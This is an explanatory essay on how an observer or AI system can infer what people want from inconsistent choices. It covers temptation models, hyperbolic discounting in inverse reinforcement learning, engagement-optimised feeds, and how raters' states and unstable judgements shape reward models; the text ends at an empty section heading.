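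Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) showed that even a request to the barman can come from one consistent ranking. In their model, a person ranks menus, knowing she will later choose an option from one of them. Each option *x* has an ordinary value *u*(*x*) and a temptation value *v*(*x*). She chooses the option with the highest sum of the two, and a menu is worth that sum minus the highest temptation value on it. If she resists temptation, the effort of resisting makes the menu worth less to her than the ordinary value of the option she chooses.

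Suppose stopping at two drinks has an ordinary value of 10 and no temptation value, and a third drink has an ordinary value of 6 and a temptation value of 3. If the barman will serve her only two, the menu is worth 10. If a third drink is available, her totals are 10 for stopping and 9 for drinking, so she stops, but the third drink's temptation value is subtracted and the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. She prefers the shorter menu even though she would stop at two with either. She never reverses a preference, and her ranking of menus never changes.

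Two evaluators could produce the same ranking of menus. Suppose her sober evaluator expects to control the choice only one time in four when a third drink is available. The longer menu is then worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, as before. Her choice at nine would help to distinguish the accounts, because Gul and Pesendorfer's drinker always stops and the other usually doesn't. But if she has a third drink every time, her choice fits both accounts. Her temptation value may be high enough to determine the choice, or a second evaluator may be making it.

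George Ainslie also explains self-control without a second evaluator. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* argues that people can resist temptation by treating each choice as a prediction of later ones, with no separate faculty of will and no incompatible goals among brain centres. A woman who has a third drink tonight has reason to expect that she will do the same next Thursday, so more than one evening is at stake. Because her choices depend on what she predicts about herself, the same incentives can lead to different choices.

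### What could supply the missing evidence

Counting evaluators therefore requires a limit on their number and some evidence beyond the choices. The easiest evidence to collect is the person's state. Kalai and colleagues observe that two rankings explain the diner's choices convincingly partly because it is easy to say when each applies. A breathalyzer can show which ranking applies to the drinker, just as the presence of frog's legs on the menu shows which applies to the diner.

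Suppose someone picks a drink from every menu of two or three that can be made from the same three drinks, once sober and once drunk. There are 24 × 24 = 576 possible patterns of choice, and only 36 of them fit one ranking in each state, so the claim that she has a sober ranking and a drunk ranking could easily turn out to be false. In six of those 36 patterns the two rankings are the same, so she needs only one. But the experimenter has to decide beforehand which states to record. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as drunk, hungry, tired, stressed and in company, give 32 combinations, and anyone who picks among them afterwards can explain almost any unexpected choice by adding a new evaluator.

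Recorded states show where judgements differ but not whether one of them is a mistake. Regret is better evidence of a mistake if it crosses states, as when the drinker says at nine, while still drinking, that she shouldn't be. Her wish on Friday morning that she had stopped at two drinks is weaker evidence, because she is sober again. If she has two evaluators, that regret only repeats the judgement behind her plan to stop. At nine she might equally regret having made such a dull plan.

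Someone could also ask her, in each state, what she thinks of her judgements in the other. At six she might say that drink makes her forget about Friday. At nine she might agree, and add that her sober judgement should decide. She would then accept the same authority in both states, even though she ranks the evenings differently in each. Or she might instead say at nine that she remembers Friday, and that at six she is too anxious about work to know what a good evening is worth. That disagreement would fit the several-evaluators view better.

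Such answers are still behaviour, so the theorem covers them too. Taking her at her word means assuming that she doesn't mean the opposite of what she says, though most people would accept that assumption. A more practical worry is that people's judgements about their own rationality are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say they value. If a friend asks the drinker only once which of her states should decide, her answer may depend on how he puts the question, so he would need to ask on several Thursdays, at both hours, and in more than one way.

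## Learning from people who give in to temptation

An assistant that watches the drinker order a third drink every Thursday cannot work out what she wants from her behaviour alone. It also has to assume something about how her choices relate to what she wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Most researchers in it assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. On that assumption, someone who smokes every day and wishes she didn't must want to smoke. Two groups of researchers have instead modelled people who give in to temptation. One group models a person as having a single utility function and a bias, and the other models her as two decision-makers who want different things.

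### Two walks to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person with a single utility function, and adds false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by *d* is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and delays are counted in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so a month ahead she prefers to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day comes.

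A *naive* planner fails to plan for such reversals because she assumes that she will later weigh the options as she does now. A *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts the reversals and plans around them.

In the main example, Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated. Each walks to lunch in a small town with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a doughnut shop. The short route to the cafe passes the farther branch. Evans and colleagues give no utilities for this example, so suppose that the cafe is worth 11 to both women, a doughnut is worth 6, and *k* is 1 with delays in minutes. From the starting point, their options look like this:

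| Destination | Minutes away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 3 | 6/4 = 1.50 |
| Farther doughnut shop | 4 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| Cafe by the short route | 5 | 11/6 = 1.83 |
| Cafe by the long route | 6 | 11/7 = 1.57 |

Alice takes the short route to the cafe because it has the highest value. Four minutes later she is outside the farther doughnut shop, where a doughnut is worth 6 and the cafe, still a minute away, is worth 11/2 = 5.5, so she goes in. Beth foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut worth only 1.20 to her now, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go to the nearer doughnut shop, since she would end up with a doughnut either way.

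If Alice had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she had wanted only the cafe, she would have kept walking. The algorithm compares many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, and gives more weight to those that make the observed walk likely. It infers that Alice either chooses very erratically or is naive and values the cafe more than a doughnut, but not much more. With a doughnut worth 6, the cafe must be worth more than 9 to her, or she would have gone to the nearer shop, and less than 12, or she would have resisted the farther one. Beth's detour implies a value between 10.5 and 12.

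Evans and colleagues also gave the algorithm data on three of one person's lunches. She ate at a doughnut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. The algorithm estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. An algorithm without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as noise.

### How people explained the same walks

To see whether these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the walks. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had seen her choose the cafe before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

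Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations. Some suggested that Alice hadn't known the nearer doughnut shop was open, or that she liked the farther one better. Others thought Beth had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The algorithm and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation.

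The result for the three lunches is weaker. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided.

Agreement with human judges also does not show that the algorithm is right, because Alice and Beth are invented and cannot correct the judges. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard. The algorithm counts only Alice's utilities before discounting as her preferences, so it could not have concluded that she had one ranking at the start and another at the shop door, and that neither was mistaken.

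### The gym membership

An algorithm that makes the right assumptions about someone's bias can still fail to learn what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) introduces this problem with the example of a woman at the front desk of a gym. Buying a membership gives her a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the desk, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

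A naive planner buys the gym membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner, who buys the membership and exercises because she sticks to the preferences she had when she bought it. They point out that it is no longer clear which policy is best. Only exponential discounting, which reduces a reward by the same percentage for each step of delay, rules out such reversals of preference, and under it the three planners behave alike.

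Suppose an algorithm knows that a woman is naive, knows exactly how impatient she is, and can watch her as often as it likes. It still could not tell these two women apart:

| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second woman | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The second woman enjoys signing up for things and gets nothing out of exercise. Each woman values buying at 1 unit more than going home when she is at the desk, and exercising at 1 unit less than going home when she is at the gym. They therefore choose the same actions and make random slips equally often. But if we add up the rewards without discounting, the first woman gets 13 from buying and exercising, while the second gets 0 from buying and exercising and 1 from buying and going home. An assistant that serves their undiscounted preferences should send the first to exercise and leave the second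 alone, but it cannot tell which is which.

Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment where each episode ends within a fixed number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but makes different choices optimal once the discounting changes. This holds for all three kinds of planner. Normative assumptions like those Armstrong and Mindermann call for therefore reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it.

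Observing people in more than one environment may reduce the ambiguity further. If the gym were about to close for good, the second woman would still buy a membership and the first would not.

### Two systems and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all of a bowl of crisps. The host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or she may hope the host will take the bowl away even as she reaches for another. In the paper's model, the platform aims to make its users happy but can observe only how much they watch.

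In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. Each video appeals to the impulsive system with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user automatically watches the next video. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system gets an average value *v* from each video while it remains interested, and after each video it stays interested with probability *q*. It also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing, for every video she watches.

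On average, the reflective system wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos, and the impulsive system adds another *p*/(1 − *p*) after that interest has run out. The user therefore watches

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

videos per visit, and the reflective system's net gain is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective system also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if it expects a loss. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1:

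| Content | Videos per visit | Reflective system's gain |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More lasting interest: *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish: *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| *q* = 0.75, *p* = 8/9 | 12 | 0 |
| *q* = 0.75, *p* = 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the platform sees viewing rise from four videos to five, but the user is better off in one case and worse off in the other. If the platform can change only the moreishness of its content and keeps increasing it as long as viewing rises, it will stop at twelve videos, where the visit is worth nothing to the reflective system. If it goes slightly further, its heaviest users will suddenly quit.

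Moreishness is not always bad for the user. If videos with *p* = 0.5 were also more valuable, at 3.5 each, the reflective system's gain would be 9, compared with 8 at the start. A platform therefore needs other evidence to interpret longer visits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they are and checking whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. They also suggest adding breaks, because if many people leave as soon as a break interrupts them, the impulsive system was probably keeping them there.

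Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having two systems, but they judge whether she is better off by the reflective system alone. They acknowledge that one could describe her as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat the reflective system's as her "actual" preferences. This choice affects the result. At *p* = 0.8, the impulsive system leads her to watch four more videos, which leaves the reflective system 4 units worse off. If the impulsive system's enjoyment also counted, and it got 2 units from each of those videos, the extra viewing would be a net gain of 4 units.

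### Feeds built on what people say they want

Several experiments have compared what keeps people on social media with what they say they want to see. In the most detailed, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. In Twitter's own tests, it had kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did.

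For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed. The political tweets it chose kept people's attention and expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed, but users rated them 0.18 standard deviations lower.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from each user's ten highest-rated tweets. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, though it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the algorithm's feed did, but about as much towards the other side. Favouring one's own side therefore seems to be something people want on reflection, as well as an impulse that algorithms exploit. The simulation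 had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and nobody used the feed, so we don't know how long people would have stayed with it.

More recent work suggests that the result depends on how people are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. Participants who specified their preferences through a structured manual process were almost evenly split, at 33% and 28%. If both methods recorded a settled reflective preference equally well, we would expect their feeds to be similarly popular. An interview may help people form a preference as well as report one.

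*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When these participants designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable posts and considered the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement. The study excluded four people whose behaviour matched what they said, so it cannot show how common the gap is. The participants were also choosing for someone else, and they may be stricter about another person's feed than their own.

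Platforms have a commercial reason to prefer engagement. According to *Bonsai* (2025), Meta found in 2020 that partly chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers re-ranked posts to reduce polarisation, and overall people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. The re-ranking did not use people's stated preferences, so the result shows only that existing feeds do not always maximise time spent.

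### Whether the reflective preference is the real one

Evans et al. and Kleinberg et al. make opposite assumptions about how many decision-makers a person has, but both would have an assistant side with the person's long-run preference. The simplest argument for doing so is that people regret giving in. Kleinberg et al. suggest measuring this by comparing the time users say they want to spend on a platform with the time they actually spend. In the example with *p* = 0.8, a user wants to watch four videos and watches eight.

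In their model, however, regret can come only from the reflective system, so a survey after the session captures only one side of the conflict. The same may be true of the drinker's regret on Friday. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people stay off social media for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which these people seemed no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. If the impulsive system had been providing a large benefit that surveys about the feed don't measure, we would expect people to miss it.

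A second argument is that people will go out of their way to avoid temptation. Beth walks an extra minute, and some users add break reminders to their feeds. This effort is hard to explain if a person is content to do whatever she wants at the time, though Gul and Pesendorfer's drinker would also make it with a single consistent ranking. There are also few obvious examples of people going out of their way to make themselves give in. But this asymmetry may arise because planning ahead defines the reflective side. An evaluator that never thinks about the future cannot act to control it, however strong its preferences are. A drunk person can sometimes plan, though. At nine o'clock, the drinker might buy two rounds in advance to make it harder to leave at ten.

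Reflective planners can also be misinformed. Beth's detour could reflect prudence or a false belief that the noodle shop was open. In the second case, an assistant that treated her plan as authoritative would lead her to a closed shop. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues can allow for such mistakes because it infers beliefs as well as preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the reflective system correctly estimates what a visit will be worth, but a person who has never enjoyed a long evening online, or a third drink, may misjudge its value.

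A plan can also be rigid. The resolute woman exercises at the gym because she preferred to when she was at the desk, but a preference has no special authority because she formed it there. If a friend had given her the membership and she had first thought about exercise at the gym door, she would have resolved to go home. To say that her earlier preference is the real one, we need a reason to favour the moment when she formed it over other moments.

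One could avoid choosing a moment by using her utilities before discounting, as Evans and colleagues do. But this may favor a plan she doesn't want at any point when she has to decide. Suppose the benefits of exercise are worth 26 instead of 30. At the desk, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 26/3 = −0.33, so she would rather go home. If she already had a membership, exercising would be worth −16 + 26/2 = −3, and she would still rather go home. Without discounting, the plan is worth 9, so an assistant that served her undiscounted utilities would sign her up and send her to exercise over her objections at both stages. That might be right, but the assistant could not justify it as following the plan she made at the desk.

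What people say on reflection may not be what they want. Kim and colleagues asked their participants to design a feed for someone else partly because people tend to describe their own wishes in ways that make them look good. The drinker's plan to stop at two could likewise reflect what her colleagues would think more than which evening she prefers.

### People who are still learning

A person may also behave inconsistently because she doesn't yet know what she likes. Someone who watches comedies for a month and then only thrillers may have discovered that she prefers thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can prove about such a person from her choices, without seeing how much she enjoys them.

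They first assume only that she is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that her average regret shrinks towards zero. Regret here is the difference between the reward she has received and what she would have received by making the best choice every time. An observer can then identify her best option by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from using this rule is at most 1 more than her own.

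The observer is not guaranteed to learn anything more. Suppose a person watches the same film every night. She may love it and get nothing from any other, or she may like all films equally. Both possibilities fit her behaviour, and she has no regret in either case. If the film were unavailable, an assistant would have no basis for choosing a replacement.

The observer can learn more from someone who keeps choosing every option some of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who follows the noisy-choice formula from the water and beer example. She chooses better options more often as her estimates of their worth become more accurate. If she eventually chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%, and the noise level is 1, then thrillers are worth about 1.25 units more to her than comedies, and comedies 0.69 more than westerns. If her estimates improve quickly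 enough and she keeps trying every option, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. But the observer must know how noisy her choices are, and no real person follows the formula exactly.

Both results assume that there is one reward function to learn, but the drinker may have two. By her sober ratings of the two evenings (10 and 6), she loses 4 units each Thursday that she has a third drink, so if she has one every week, her average regret never shrinks. By her nine o'clock ratings, she loses nothing. An observer who watched her at the bar and assumed that she was learning what she wanted would therefore conclude that the third drink was best. If the observer saw only that at six every Thursday she books a taxi for nine, the rule of trusting her last choice would lead to the opposite conclusion.

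## Raters who train AI systems: what one reward model learns from mixed states

Developers who train language models rarely know what state their raters are in, whereas someone watching the drinker can at least see whether she is sober. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe what a typical data set contains: a prompt, two responses, the rater's choice, often a time, and sometimes a rater identifier. It usually leaves out the rater's workload, her breaks and what she read beforehand. Developers then fit one reward model to choices that people may have made in many different states.

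### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each response *y* a score *r*(*y*). The probability that a rater prefers *y* to another response *y′* is then

1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)])).

This is the noisy-choice formula from the water and beer example, with the noise set to 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, or labels, as closely as possible.

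A reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who judges it or when. Suppose 70% of the labels favour one of two responses, so the model learns to score it 0.85 higher than the other. Every rater might choose that response 70% of the time, or 70% of raters might always choose it while the rest never do. Every rater might also choose it when rested and reject it when tired, with 30% of the labels coming from tired raters. The model learns the same difference in all three cases, treating the raters as one evaluator whose answers are noisy.

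### A shift in a fifth of the labels

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk change the formula so that a response's score also depends on the rater's state. The Bradley-Terry model holds within each state, but the developer fits the reward model to the average over all states. Random effects of state still cancel out in a large data set, but the effect of a common state does not if it always pushes choices the same way.

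In their example, raters in a normal state split evenly between two responses. Under strain, the probability that they choose the first rises by 0.15, to 0.65. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, the average probability of choosing the first is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53. The reward model fits this average by scoring the first response higher than the second by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

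That lead is small, but the next stage of training can magnify it. This stage penalises the language model, with strength λ, for moving away from its starting point. If the training works perfectly, an extra lead of Δ*r* multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(Δ*r*/λ). With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3, so two responses that were equally likely at first end up at 77% and 23%. With λ at 0.05, they end up at 92% and 8%. Real training departs from these figures because it stops short of the ideal and many other features of a response affect its score.

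Raters may also be under strain at the same time, since many work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same material. In this model, such correlation reduces how much the developer learns from each label, because 200 colleagues who tend to answer alike provide less information than 200 strangers, but it does not raise the average shift above 0.03. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk account for the lost information by dividing the number of raters by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so their answers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error of an evenly split vote rises from 1.6 percentage points to about 7, which makes a shift of 3 points very hard to detect on a single pair of responses.

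The usual quality checks would not help much either. Developers often measure how much raters agree, but raters under the same strain may agree with one another. Developers also test a reward model on labels held out from training. If those labels come from the same workforce, they contain the same shift, and the model will seem accurate.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers in their example for illustration and have not measured the effect in any deployed system. Their evidence that raters work under strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced large volumes of disturbing material, insecure contracts and little psychological support. The same workers may also compare chatbot responses, or raters may see distressing prompts while comparing responses, but public sources do not show how often either happens. Brief stress in the laboratory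 had no reliable effect on ordinary choices about money, but this finding may be a poor guide to the effects of months of distressing work.

They predict that strained raters will favour responses that acknowledge emotion immediately, validate it without conditions and delay practical suggestions. A language model that has learned this preference should respond that way to prompts about grief or loneliness but not to factual questions. To test this, they propose collecting at least five responses to each of 200 prompts and measuring features such as how early the first validating sentence appears.

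A positive result would not establish the cause, because a company may have designed its model to be warm, or the model may have learned warmth from its example responses. The most direct prediction is that raters prefer validation more strongly the more disturbing material they have seen, but only companies have the records to test this. A shift may also come from an AI system's ratings rather than a person's. In the planned pilot study, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o provided some of the preference ratings used to train the models, so any bias in its judgements could pass directly to them.

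Calling such a shift a bias also assumes that the unstrained judgement is the right one. Under the projection bias model, a calm rater who judges a reply to someone in distress has to imagine a state she is not in, and may undervalue comfort just as the satisfied patients undervalued an extra dose. A distressed rater may be better at judging how the reply will feel, even if she is worse at judging whether it will help in the long run. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk themselves ask whose preferences should define the aim of training, and what state those people should be in.

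### How pooling ranks three replies

Mixing states changes the gap between two responses' scores, and with three or more responses it can also give the highest score to one that is worthless in one of the states. In 2024, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed how this happens when labels depend on something the developer has not recorded, which they call hidden context. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting method that adds up the shares of comparisons a response wins against each of the others.

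When the scores fit the data best, the number of wins the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually has. If raters compare every pair equally often, an option has more predicted wins than another only if its score is higher. The order of the scores therefore matches the order of total wins, whatever mixture of states produced those wins.

Suppose raters compare three replies to someone whose mother is seriously ill. Reply A gives practical steps, C offers only sympathy, and B combines the two. The table shows how much each reply is worth in each state:

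| Reply | Rested (60% of labels) | Distressed (40% of labels) | Average worth | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

If raters make no mistakes, rested raters always prefer A to B and B to C, and distressed raters always have the reverse preferences. In the pooled labels, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model ranks it first. Yet B is nearly the best reply in both states and has by far the highest average. B loses to A because labels record which reply a rater prefers but not by how much. Rested raters only barely prefer A to B, while distressed raters strongly prefer B to A, but rested raters provide more of the labels.

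The fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. If a language model starts out equally likely to give each reply, ideal training with λ at 0.1 would make it give A 93% of the time and B 6%. A distressed user would almost always get A, which is worth nothing to her.

Noisier labels would improve this result. Suppose that raters in each state choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the worths in the table as scores. Rested raters then choose A over B only 55% of the time, and distressed raters choose C over B at the same rate. The Borda counts become 1.44 for B, 0.93 for A and 0.63 for C, so B comes first. Raters waver between nearly equal replies, so their labels contain some information about how close the replies are. In this example, A comes first only if raters pick the slightly better reply more than 87.5% of the time.

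A developer cannot tell from noise-free labels whether B is a good compromise. If B were worth 0.2 in both states instead of 4.8, every rater would make the same choices, but B would be nearly as bad as the worst reply in each state, and A would have the highest average. To tell these two cases apart, the developer would also need to know how strongly raters preferred one reply to another.

B's higher average also depends on comparing worth across states. A rough comparison is enough, because B keeps the highest average unless a point counts for less than a sixteenth as much in the distressed state as in the rested state, or more than 36 times as much. But Schelling suspected that the utilities of one person's selves may be impossible to compare or add. If they are, the average has no meaning, and a developer would have to combine the two rankings in another way.

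### Ratings that change on a second reading

The example assumes that raters have a definite ranking in each state. Ghafouri and colleagues, who reported the three different scores for a greeting, doubt that they always do. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. People give such answers, called *non-attitudes*, when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. It partly reflects what she cares about, but she may judge differently when other considerations seem more important.

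Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two data sets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, some of which the same person scored more than once. The other data set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. A rating of 0 meant completely harmless, like a question about the weather in Seattle, and 100 meant as harmful as asking how to traffic children across borders. This data set contains similar prompts but no exact repeats.

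In PRISM, the researchers began with 136 pairs of very similar exchanges that one person had scored at least 15 points apart. In more than half of them, the two responses were not identical, so different scores may have been reasonable. Requiring the same prompt, the same response and the same model left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified them as follows:

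| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

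A measurement artefact is a score that seems to come from confusion or inattention. The researchers had no direct evidence of what the raters were thinking, so they judged each case by its content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, but this does not confirm the classification, because the type of content was one of the criteria. They also had no records of the raters' states, so they could not distinguish someone who scored the answer about Kanye West 87 when rested and 54 when tired from someone who gave the same two scores because they thought of different considerations each time.

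In the harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that made the same request in different words. For three such pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was also lower for the second request, at 65, than for the first, at 80. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have noticed differences that the researcher thought unimportant.

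Their best-known figure is 18.6%, the share of prompts for which removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. Their appendix gives smaller numbers. They simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above the midpoint. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7%). These add up to 28 verdicts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may be the share of prompts on which the two halves disagree. If so, it overstates the effect of removing either half.

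Their measure of consistency also has a problem. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of her ratings varied. But Li and colleagues had deliberately generated prompts on the same subjects at different levels of harm. Someone who distinguishes carefully between minor and serious invasions of privacy may give them very different ratings and so seem inconsistent, while someone who gives 80 to anything about privacy will seem perfectly consistent.

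The more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable raters are more permissive. The gap could partly reflect a difference between people who judge by subject and people who judge by detail. Li and colleagues found other lasting differences between raters. For example, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, but such traits explained only about 2% of the variation.

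In response to possible objections, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better model of the noise in inconsistent ratings, such as one that gives each rater her own noise level, cannot recover a preference from someone who has none. If a rater is responding to the wording, they say, developers should change the question. Averaging over many labels would not cancel out mistakes that tend in one direction, but their evidence for such a tendency is the difference in harm ratings, which is hard to interpret.

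They also doubt that inattention explains all the inconsistency, because some of it came from raters who passed attention checks. Developers may come to rely less on human ratings and more on answers that a computer can check, but Ghafouri and colleagues expect human judgement to remain important for safety and personalisation. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are in the data used to train real systems or how much they affect the resulting models.

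### Instability without a second evaluator

A person can change her answer without having a second evaluator. The several-evaluators view requires a consistent ranking in each state, but someone with a non-attitude has no ranking. Someone with a constructed preference could change her mind twice in an hour while her state stays the same. Noise also produces reversals, most often when the options are nearly equal.

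In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues collected repeated judgements that help to distinguish these explanations. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependants and how much they drank before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covered the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks, so it may underestimate how often ordinary raters change their answers.

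Depending on the comparison, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer. Answers were most stable when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less stable when the features favoured different patients. We would expect this from noise around one ranking, or from people who construct a preference by weighing competing considerations. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for much of the variation, because slower answers were slightly less stable than faster ones.

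Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), so some people's standards may have changed over time. If someone instead has a second evaluator, judging by one standard when rested and another when tired, her answers should change little within a session, change more between a rested session and a tired one, and change back when she is rested again. The study repeated questions both within and between sessions, but its stability measure combines the two, and the researchers did not record whether anyone was tired.

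Without that information, the same change can support opposite conclusions. Many participants considered fewer features in later sessions. If they had become mentally tired and simplified the task, an AI system should learn from their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered most to them, it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. They also found that when they trained a model on each participant's answers, its error rate on new comparisons was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

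*It's Up to Interpretation*, a 2026 paper about readers' changing states, argues that AI training should take account of differences within a person as well as between people. In its experiments, different emotional states led to different preferences, and these differences disappeared when the labels were pooled. But the annotators were language models, which may have reproduced what people write about the effects of anger or sadness rather than how angry or sad people judge. The experiments therefore cannot show how often or how much human raters' preferences change with their emotions.

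The paper's other finding, that standard measures of agreement cannot distinguish such changes from random noise, depends less on who the annotators are. In the example of the three replies, two labels chosen at random from the comparison of A and B agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). They would agree just as often if every rater always had a 60% chance of choosing A. If the developer had recorded each rater's state, they could tell the two cases apart, because labels from the same state would agree every time in the first case and only 52% of the time in the second.

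### What better data would cost

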